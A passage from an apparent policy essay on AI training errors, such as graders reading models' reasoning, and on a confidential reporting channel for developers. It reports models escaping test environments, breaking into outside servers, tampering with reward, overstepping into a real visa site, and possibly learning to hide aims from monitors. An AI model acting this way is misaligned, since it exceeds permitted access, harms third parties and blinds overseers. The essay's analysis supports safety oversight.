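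This was not the first such error. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that a separate fault had already exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6, in fewer than 0.01% of samples. Redwood, a research group that studies how to control AI systems, argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process after finding that fault, and that a person who inspected 100 random samples would probably have caught the bigger one. The arithmetic supports this. If 8% of episodes contain the error, the chance that at least one of the 100 does is

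1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.98%

The same check would have had at most about a 1% chance of catching the smaller fault. It also works only if the inspector knows that reasoning should not be there. Redwood guesses that many teams were building environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking this in all of them, but it calls its account of events inside the company wild speculation.

Anthropic later gave an explanation that is partly consistent with this guess. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. It traced the exposed reasoning to several misconfigurations. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments for various faults. Some flawed environments had stayed in use because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings from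 the automated monitors as false alarms.

To find out what such flaws could do, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked other companies' simulated systems and tampered with its own reward. Several of Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly in the same cybersecurity simulations. The flaws were far more concentrated than in an ordinary training run, so the experiment shows what uncorrected mistakes can lead to, but not what any one of them is likely to cause.

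OpenAI found its own case of the exposed-reasoning error by building a detector and running it over past training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that models used as graders could read the reasoning of several recent OpenAI models. The affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes for one of these models, GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI concluded that the damage was probably slight, because access to the reasoning had made no easily measured difference to the graders' scores and a measure of how well people can monitor the models had stayed fairly constant.

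Redwood mostly agreed, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had. The rest of its concern was about rare behaviour. Suppose that a model revealed a dangerous aim in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and that the grader marked it down only then. The penalty would fall on

0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015

of all episodes, or 15 in a million. (Redwood's own figure is ten times higher, apparently through a slip.) The general measure might not change at all, yet in a very large training run the model could still learn to keep the aim out of its reasoning. To judge this, outsiders would need to know how much training took place, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive.

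Developers train new models partly on the output of old ones, so later models can inherit the effects of such errors even after someone corrects the scoring code.

Mistakes in AI testing can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which Claude was told it had no internet access, although a misconfiguration had connected it. The model then gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and announced three such incidents in July. It found a fourth in August, seven months after the event, when it was assembling transcripts for the outside evaluator METR and noticed a set that the first search had missed. The same partner had built the tests in all four cases.

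### Where developers can report a mistake

Most of these mistakes became public in system cards, which developers publish to describe a new model's abilities and risks, or in similar reports or post-mortems. These documents can cover any error, including one that staff caught in time, but the developer decides whether and when to mention it, and in how much detail. Anthropic's risk update, for example, omits some text to protect intellectual property.

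California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, obliges developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The law defines four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage;
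- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the deception rule can apply before harm occurs. A model that hides its shortcuts comes fairly close to meeting it, but doing so in a small experimental run would hardly raise the risk of a catastrophe.

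New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, take effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident under the New York law. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor could find a training mistake that harmed nobody, so the Illinois law may reach further than the other two laws.

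The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. Providers of high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring, will have a similar duty to report to national authorities, but the EU has postponed the rules for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

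In September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six companies have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards could include logging training mistakes, but an auditor's report to one company would not by itself inform the other five.

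Developers can also report mistakes directly to each other. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A hack that works in many companies' training environments might count as a vulnerability, but a penalty that was connected wrongly fits none of the three categories well. Only members can see what is shared, which excludes the public and other developers.

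Members of the public can use the forms many developers provide for reporting security flaws, or write to the AI Incident Database, a public collection that accepts "near harms" as well as harms. Both depend on what people outside the developer can observe. Users could have reported the goblins, but they had no way to know that a grader was reading the model's reasoning.

Employees who suspect serious danger or lawbreaking have other options. SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. The EU's AI Office has a tool for reporting breaches anonymously. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit, has set up Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders ask independent experts whether a worry is justified.

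| Channel | Who reports | What they report | Who receives it | Errors caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System cards and post-mortems | Developers | What they choose | The public | Yes, if the developer wishes |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Critical safety incidents | State emergency office | Rarely |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large developers | Critical safety incidents | The state | Rarely |
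| Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | Large developers and, from 2028, their auditors | Much as in California and New York, plus audits | The state | Possibly, through audits |
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable models | Serious incidents | AI Office | No |
| White House accord | Auditors of six companies | Depends on standards due in January 2027 | Not yet clear | Possibly |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities | Other members | Some |
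| Public forms and databases | Anyone | Flaws and harms visible from outside | The developer or the public | Yes, but few training mistakes |
| Whistleblower channels | Employees | Serious danger or lawbreaking | Authorities, managers or advisers | Rarely |

### Errors that fall between the channels

An engineer at an AI company might find that a training penalty was applied to the wrong text, remove it the same afternoon and restart the run. If the mistake hurt nobody and broke no law, the incident laws do not apply and there is no wrongdoing for a whistleblower to report. Engineers at other companies may be making the same mistake, but they will hear of it only if the first company publishes it. By contrast, the English reporting duty for higher-risk buildings can apply to a miscalculated load even if somebody finds and corrects it during construction.

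Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each made a version of the exposed-reasoning error. If one of them had published it earlier, the other two might have looked for it sooner. Publication alone would not have been enough, since Anthropic repeated the error after finding it once in its own work.

A company that publishes its mistakes also attracts criticism that a silent company avoids. Redwood Research thanked Anthropic for its openness in an article, but still accused it of "inadequate processes" in the title. In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the scoring. OpenAI later discovered that it had not. When the article appeared, OpenAI's record was clean because no one had looked for the problem, much as a hospital unit may record few drug errors because its staff don't report them.

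Developers still have reasons to publish. OpenAI showed Redwood a draft of its findings and added answers to Redwood's most important questions, and Redwood's review largely supported OpenAI's conclusions. A developer that discloses a mistake before anyone else discovers it can also explain it in its own words. These reasons are strongest for a company with a safety reputation to protect.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

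An employee who thinks a mistake should be public, but whose employer disagrees, could talk to an outside expert. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute involving such contact. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. The three published an open letter on 8 October, and OpenAI replied publicly the next day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

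OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly what information was involved.

The three researchers OpenAI dismissed deny mishandling information. Korbak reported being told that the dismissal was over how Korbak had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in after a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the letter says that Balesni took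 care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without the documents. Companies have legitimate secrets, and an employee can break a confidentiality rule while meaning well. The three have an interest in saying they suffered for their principles, and OpenAI has an interest in denying it.

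The effect on other staff depends more on what they believe than on who is right. The letter says former colleagues are now afraid to speak and work in ways that were normal at OpenAI until the dismissals. This is the judgement of people who had just left, and nobody appears to have surveyed those who stayed. But the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate. Staff know that three colleagues lost their jobs over how they handled information, and unless the company has told them more than it told the public, they do not know exactly what was and wasn't allowed.

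Balesni's case is relevant to training mistakes because someone who describes one to an outsider would normally remove the confidential details first, as Balesni did, according to the letter. An employer can still disagree afterwards about what was confidential, and it knows who sent the material. SB 53 offers limited help because it protects disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to independent evaluators such as METR.

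## Could AI developers run a confidential channel?

No scheme like CROSS seems to exist for AI training mistakes. Since 2025 several groups have proposed similar schemes, most of them modeled on ASRS, but usually for other kinds of failure.

### Proposals so far

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend that governments collect reports of harm from AI systems in use. They cite ASRS as an example of confidential reporting, and warn that people often fail to report even when the law requires it. They think reporting works better when reporters and regulators both want the problem solved, or when reporters are protected from penalties (a safe harbour). They also suggest that an agency could share anonymised findings with other developers, which is close to what CROSS does for engineers.

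*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites Chatzipanagiotis for two further lessons from aviation: reporting should be separate from liability, and the operator, regulator and investigator should be separate from one another. An AI company that finds a mistake in its own training currently acts as both operator and investigator.

Other proposals focus on near misses. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents during training and internal use. It also recommends trialling safe harbours for candid, early reports. According to the brief, California officials said that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the state's reporting threshold. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) calls for low-effort near-miss channels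 in organisations that use AI.

The Frontier Model Forum (2026) thinks voluntary channels generally suit near misses better than formal reporting. It represents companies that a new reporting duty would bind, so it has an interest in taking this view. But England has both kinds of reporting for buildings, and the voluntary scheme covers many cases that the legal duty leaves out.

In October 2026 three American agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits. It defines a near miss as an event that made such an incident imminent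 or reasonably foreseeable.

Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, gives an example from Anthropic's tests. When a practice form failed to load, a model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. If an engineer connects a penalty to the wrong text, that is a human error rather than an agent's action, so it would count as a near miss only if it made behaviour like the model's foreseeable.

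The newest proposal for a confidential scheme is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Contributors from Cisco, Nvidia, Hugging Face and other companies drafted it, and the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presented it for comment on 4 August. SAFE would collect reports of AI security incidents and near misses in confidence, and no single company would control its findings. Members would have four business days to report an incident to the exchange and 30 days to publish a preliminary account, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

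Members would have to report incidents such as an AI system breaking into another organisation's computers or exposing confidential information, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). An engineer who corrected a scoring error before it did any harm would have no such incident to report. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also do not appear to belong to the alliance behind SAFE.

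The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### The parts of CROSS that would transfer

| Part | CROSS | A channel for training mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters | Engineers in many firms | Staff of a handful of developers |
| Host | Professional institutions, with public money | No obvious equivalent |
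| De-identification | Works for most ordinary buildings | Often fails, because so few firms could be the source |
| Panel | Applies well-understood mechanics | Has little settled theory and no access to the model |
| Publication | Free to everyone | Some details are trade secrets or could help attackers |
| Follow-up | None, since readers are too numerous | Feasible, since the host could ask every developer |

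A confidential channel for AI developers could receive very few reports. In the early 2020s CROSS received about one report a year for every 580 members of IStructE. If 3,000 people worked on training at the leading developers (an invented figure), the same rate would produce about five reports a year. People who train models may make reportable mistakes more often than people who design buildings, because they change their code all the time, but they don't have a tradition of reporting mistakes to outsiders.

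*Practicing Just Culture in Biomedical Laboratories* (2025), based on interviews with 15 laboratory workers and five aviation workers, found that the laboratory workers were extremely reluctant to report incidents. Aviation law requires a just culture, but laboratories' safety systems do not include one. AI developers are more like laboratories than airlines in this respect, and the dismissals at OpenAI will have made some of their staff more cautious.

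Finding a host is also difficult, because no professional institution has the standing among AI researchers that IStructE has among structural engineers. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the US government run a voluntary reporting hub. NIST sets standards and does not punish developers, so it could run the hub, as NASA does for aviation. However, the October guidance has companies share information with both NIST and the NSA, an intelligence agency, and some researchers might not want their names to reach the NSA.

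The developers already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which has an agreement to share information. The forum would suit reports from companies, but individual employees would have less reason to trust it because its members are the employers they need protection from. It is also hard to judge how well the agreement works, because the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit, found the details of its use unclear.

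An independent non-profit is probably the best choice to run the channel. Several developers and at least one charitable foundation could pay for it in advance, so that no company could threaten its budget after an embarrassing report. Connell warns that even a subtle appearance of bias can make people less willing to report.

### How six developers change the odds

Removing names protects people only if many others could have written the report. As an illustration, suppose that six developers train the most advanced models and two of them use the method described in a report. A reader who knows this has an even chance of naming the right firm. If a team of eight worked on the method there, the reader's chance of picking the reporter is

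1/2 × 1/8 = 1/16

The reporter's manager already knows which firm is involved, so the manager has a one in eight chance of guessing who made the report. The chance rises to one in three if only three members of the team had access to the scoring code.

These odds are far worse than those an engineer faces. For the owner of the small practice described earlier, a one-in-eight chance of exposure would raise the expected cost from £100 to £25,000. A manager who is only guessing may not punish anyone, but a team member cannot count on that.

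Readers may also guess the source from how willing each firm is to let its staff report. If one of the two firms is three times as likely as the other to allow it, a reader should put the chance that the report came from that firm at 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. Readers would then mostly suspect the more open firm, even when its rival had made the mistake.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incidents involving AI agents, recommends replacing narrative with standard categories, each broad enough to contain several reports. This protects reporters but removes most of what makes a CROSS report useful. If the host received 40 reports a year and wanted at least five in each category, it could have at most eight categories. If one were "scoring errors", an engineer who read that there had been six would not know what to check.

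### What other protections would cost

| Protection | What it hides | What developers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying publication by a year | Which recent model or training run was affected | Time, during which others may train several models with the same fault |
| Pooling reports from several firms | Which firm supplied which detail | The sequence of events in each case, and the months spent waiting for more reports |
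| Circulating reports to members only | The mistake, from the press and public | Lessons for smaller developers and academics, and outside criticism of the explanation |
| Taking reports from firms and not individuals | Which employee raised the problem | Mistakes that staff hide from managers or that lawyers hold back |

Pooling gives less protection than it seems to. If three of the six firms contribute to a pooled report, an accusation against any one firm still has a 50% chance of being right, but it does less damage because two other firms made the same mistake. If only two firms use the method and both contribute, the report exposes both. Pooling can also be slow. If reports on a particular kind of mistake arrive every four months on average, the host will wait about eight months after the first to collect three.

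Circulating a report only to members sends it to the people most likely to recognise its source, because researchers move between developers and know roughly what former colleagues are working on. CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, by a pilot who once reported to ASRS, argues that reports can stay confidential while everyone gets the lessons. The pilot does not accept commercial embarrassment as a safety reason for withholding them.

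Reports from firms may still be valuable, since Soane found that many of the most useful CROSS reports came from organisations that had already solved the problem they reported. A company could also give its staff standing permission to report certain mistakes, so that lawyers and managers don't vet every report, but this would still depend on the company's consent.

The host can avoid part of the trade-off by sending every developer the recommended check within days and publishing the details of the incident later, once it has combined them with other reports or disguised them. For example, "Make sure your scoring code cannot read the model's reasoning" is useful advice to any company that trains models with reinforcement learning, and it reveals almost nothing about who made the mistake.

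### Trade secrets, contracts and competition law

An account of a training mistake also shows what a company was trying to do. If the company spent millions of dollars finding out that a training method fails, its rivals could save that money by reading the report. American trade secret law can protect knowledge of failed methods as well as successful ones. A company can normally tell a secret to a host that has promised confidentiality without losing this protection, but it loses the protection once the host publishes the secret.

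Bommasani and colleagues point out that companies lose little commercially by disclosing what their competitors already know. Competitors know that the leading developers train models with rewards, but not how each developer calculates them. Most reports could therefore describe the type of fault without giving the reward formula. Even so, *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that fear of exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting, and gives the Biological Weapons Convention as an example.

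Employees of AI companies usually sign contracts that forbid them to reveal confidential information. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of the law. Connecting a penalty to the wrong text does not usually break any law, so this protection would rarely apply. The employer would have to give written permission for reports, state what they may contain, and promise not to look for the author. If it refused, an employee who reported a mistake could lose their job even if the host carefully guarded their name.

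Competition law limits what rivals may tell each other, because they could use the information to avoid competing. Prices and launch dates are the riskiest subjects, and the host should remove them from every report. Sharing a description of a software fault is much safer, especially if the host publishes it to everyone. Members could face more legal risk if they agreed to abandon a training method, so the host should offer advice and leave each company to decide what to do.

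### Courts and attackers

Hoefer notes that a candid report can show what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. These details would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as they would help another developer. The software company TinyFish reports in its newsletter, *Flight Recorders Without Immunity*, that regulators and affected parties "retain their legal rights" under the SAFE draft. An American lawyer could therefore subpoena the exchange's records.

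The host could delete names quickly, as CROSS does, but a developer that expects a lawsuit has to keep its own records. Connell describes stronger protection in a medical scheme that NASA helped set up for the US Department of Veterans Affairs, where a federal statute shields the data from legal discovery. An AI channel would need a new law to get the same protection. Until then, it would be safest to accept only reports of mistakes that staff corrected before anyone was hurt, since those are unlikely to lead to a claim.

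Some details in reports could also help attackers. After the attacks of September 2001, ASRS received more reports about aviation security, and Connell explains that NASA proposed a separate system with stronger protections because the reports were so sensitive. The host of an AI reporting channel would likewise need a separate procedure for sensitive reports, such as one describing an unfixed way to escape a widely used test environment. Most training mistakes are less dangerous to publish, because an outsider cannot exploit a wrongly applied penalty without controlling the training.

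Future AI models could also learn from a detailed published account of how an earlier model hid its shortcuts, because developers train models on text from the internet. The host could put a standard marker on such accounts so that developers can filter them out of training data, though this works only if developers do so.

### Whether outside experts could judge a report

The CROSS panel could assess the slab in Report 886 without visiting the house because engineers know how a stiff wall attracts load. AI developers have no comparable theory to predict how a given penalty will affect a model, so Google's staff had to compare a run that had the faulty penalty with one that did not.

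Outsiders also lack the evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains that public databases contain only what people have published or volunteered, while developers can collect full data about their own systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for independent auditors to have deep access to companies' models and training records. To protect secrets, a few auditors could examine the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict non-disclosure agreement. This may be reasonable for a yearly audit, but it would cost too much for each voluntary report and would alert the company that somebody had written one.

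A panel could still do useful work without access to the model. An extract from the scoring code and a few transcripts may be enough to show that the code scored the wrong text. The panel could not confirm from these how much the error changed the model, so it would have to present the size of the effect as the reporter's estimate. It could sometimes test the explanation by trying to reproduce the fault in a small public model, but a failure to reproduce it would prove little, because large models may respond differently.

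Many of the people best qualified to sit on the panel work for the developers, so it would depend on academics and former employees. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between jobs at AI companies and jobs in auditing. A reporting scheme could use the same rule to keep panel members from commenting on teams they had recently left.

### An invented report

This case is invented, but it resembles the penalty that affected a model's reasoning at Google. One of six developers is training a model to write software. Its scoring program subtracts points when the final answer contains needless expressions of doubt. After an update to the marker that separates the reasoning from the answer, the program scores both in 12% of episodes. The model begins to omit expressions of doubt from its reasoning, so staff who read the reasoning can no longer tell when the model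 is guessing.

Nine days later, an engineer notices that the model's reasoning contains doubts in 18% of episodes, down from 30%, while the model gives as many wrong answers as before. The engineer fixes the program, and the team goes back to a copy of the model saved before the update. Nobody outside the company was affected, and no law requires a report. The company's staff have standing permission to report corrected mistakes, so the engineer writes to the host and attaches 20 transcripts and an extract from the scoring code.

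Two designated persons confirm that the reporter works where they say they do and that the team has corrected the fault. They ask whether anyone trained a comparison model without the fault. The team had briefly trained a smaller one, and its expressions of doubt hardly changed.

Within a week, the host advises all six developers to check what their scoring code can read after any format change. The reporter's own company gets the same advice, because leaving it out would reveal the source. The designated persons then prepare the full account.

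| Original detail | Version for the panel | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| The model's internal code name | "A model trained by reinforcement learning" | All six developers train such models |
| A new marker introduced on 3 March | "A change of format" | The date would identify the training run |
| 12% of episodes over nine days | "A minority of episodes over less than a month" | Colleagues could match the exact figures to internal records |
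| A fall from 30% to 18% | "A fall of more than a third" | The same |
| The scoring code | A description of the fault | The code is a trade secret |

The panel comments that the comparison supports the engineer's explanation, but that the effect in a larger model is uncertain. It also suggests a test that any developer can run. Someone inserts a sentence that the program ought to penalise into the reasoning alone, and sees whether the score changes. If the fault affects 12% of transcripts, the chance that a random sample of 25 includes at least one of them is

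1 − 0.88²⁵ ≈ 96%

If another model scores the transcripts, its marks may vary between attempts, so the tester should have it score each transcript several times.

A lawyer approves the text and the host returns it to the engineer. The engineer knows that only one other developer penalises expressions of doubt, and asks the host to write "a penalty on writing style" instead. This makes the company harder to identify but removes a useful warning. A penalty on expressions of doubt is unusually risky if it affects the model's reasoning, because doubts are among the things that people monitoring a model most need to see.

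The host publishes the account three months after the engineer wrote in. It then asks all the developers whether they ran the test and publishes only the totals, which show that five ran it and two found a similar fault. CROSS cannot do this because it has thousands of readers. The engineer's teammates recognise the case at once, and only the company's promise protects the engineer from them or from their manager.

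### The case for a channel and the case against it

With so few developers, reporters would be easy to identify, but warnings would also be easier to deliver. CROSS has spent 20 years trying to reach engineers who have never heard of it, whereas the host of an AI scheme could reach every leading developer with six emails. A warning from one developer would often be relevant to the others because they use similar methods. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all let scoring code read a model's reasoning, and Bommasani and colleagues note that techniques for defeating one model's safeguards often work on others.

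With so few companies, however, the host may never receive the first report. Suppose that three developers make the same mistake, that each has a 50% chance of noticing it, and that staff report 20% of the mistakes they notice. The chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − 0.5 × 0.2)³ ≈ 27%

If permission from employers raised the reporting rate to 80%, the chance would be

1 − (1 − 0.5 × 0.8)³ ≈ 78%

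CROSS can miss most examples of a common mistake and still hear about it from somebody. A channel for a few AI developers has to persuade most of the people who notice a mistake to report it. (Each developer may repeat the mistake in several runs, which would improve the odds.)

A company may also prefer to let its rivals waste money on a method it knows is faulty. It would benefit from their reports without contributing any, but if every company reasoned this way, none would submit reports. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, includes a proposal for developers to pay a bond that they get back if they take part in good faith. It also discusses legal penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. Either measure would need an enforcer, and if the channel's host had that power, reporters could no longer trust it to be harmless.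 A regulator could enforce participation while a separate body received the reports.

A mistaken explanation could also do harm. If a panel blamed the wrong part of the training process and all six developers changed it, they could all introduce the same new fault. Thousands of structural designers can test a lesson against mechanics they already understand, but AI developers would need to try the change in a small training run first. The host should also publish corrections as prominently as the original advice.

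A sceptic could add that the channel would serve very few cases, because companies willing to publish their mistakes can already do so, and those determined to hide them will not let their staff report. The channel would mainly help companies that would share a lesson only if they were not named, and nobody knows how many there are. It could also speed up warnings from more open companies. Anthropic, for example, took about six months to publish one of its mistakes.

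### A small pilot

A pilot would show whether developers make enough of the same mistakes, and report enough of them, to justify a permanent scheme. Four developers could take part for two years. The pilot would accept only errors in scoring, training data or test environments that staff had corrected before they harmed anyone. Incidents that the law requires companies to report would go to the authorities instead.

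Each developer would give its staff written permission to report and promise not to try to identify or punish anyone who does. The host would need two designated persons, a lawyer and a small panel. The pilot would handle far fewer reports than CROSS, which costs about £750,000 a year, but AI specialists and American lawyers are expensive.

The host should measure five things:

- **Missed mistakes.** Auditors would choose 50 corrected mistakes at random from each developer's internal records and count how many had reached the host. The Dutch hospital study used the same approach.
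- **Speed.** The host would record the number of days between the discovery of a mistake and the first warning to other developers.
- **Use.** After each warning, every developer would state whether it had checked its own training and found the same fault.
- **Secrecy.** AI researchers who do not work for the host would try to name the developer behind each of 20 published reports. With four developers, pure guessing would get about five right. Ten or more correct answers would occur by luck only about 1.4% of the time, so a score that high would mean that the editing was failing.
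- **Treatment of reporters.** An outside researcher would survey staff anonymously about whether they had reported a mistake, why they had or had not, and whether anybody had suffered for it.

The third measure matters most. If no developer found a fault in its own training after two years of warnings, the developers may have too few mistakes in common for the channel to be useful, or the warnings may have come too late. The auditors could tell which by checking whether the developers had corrected the same faults before the warnings arrived.
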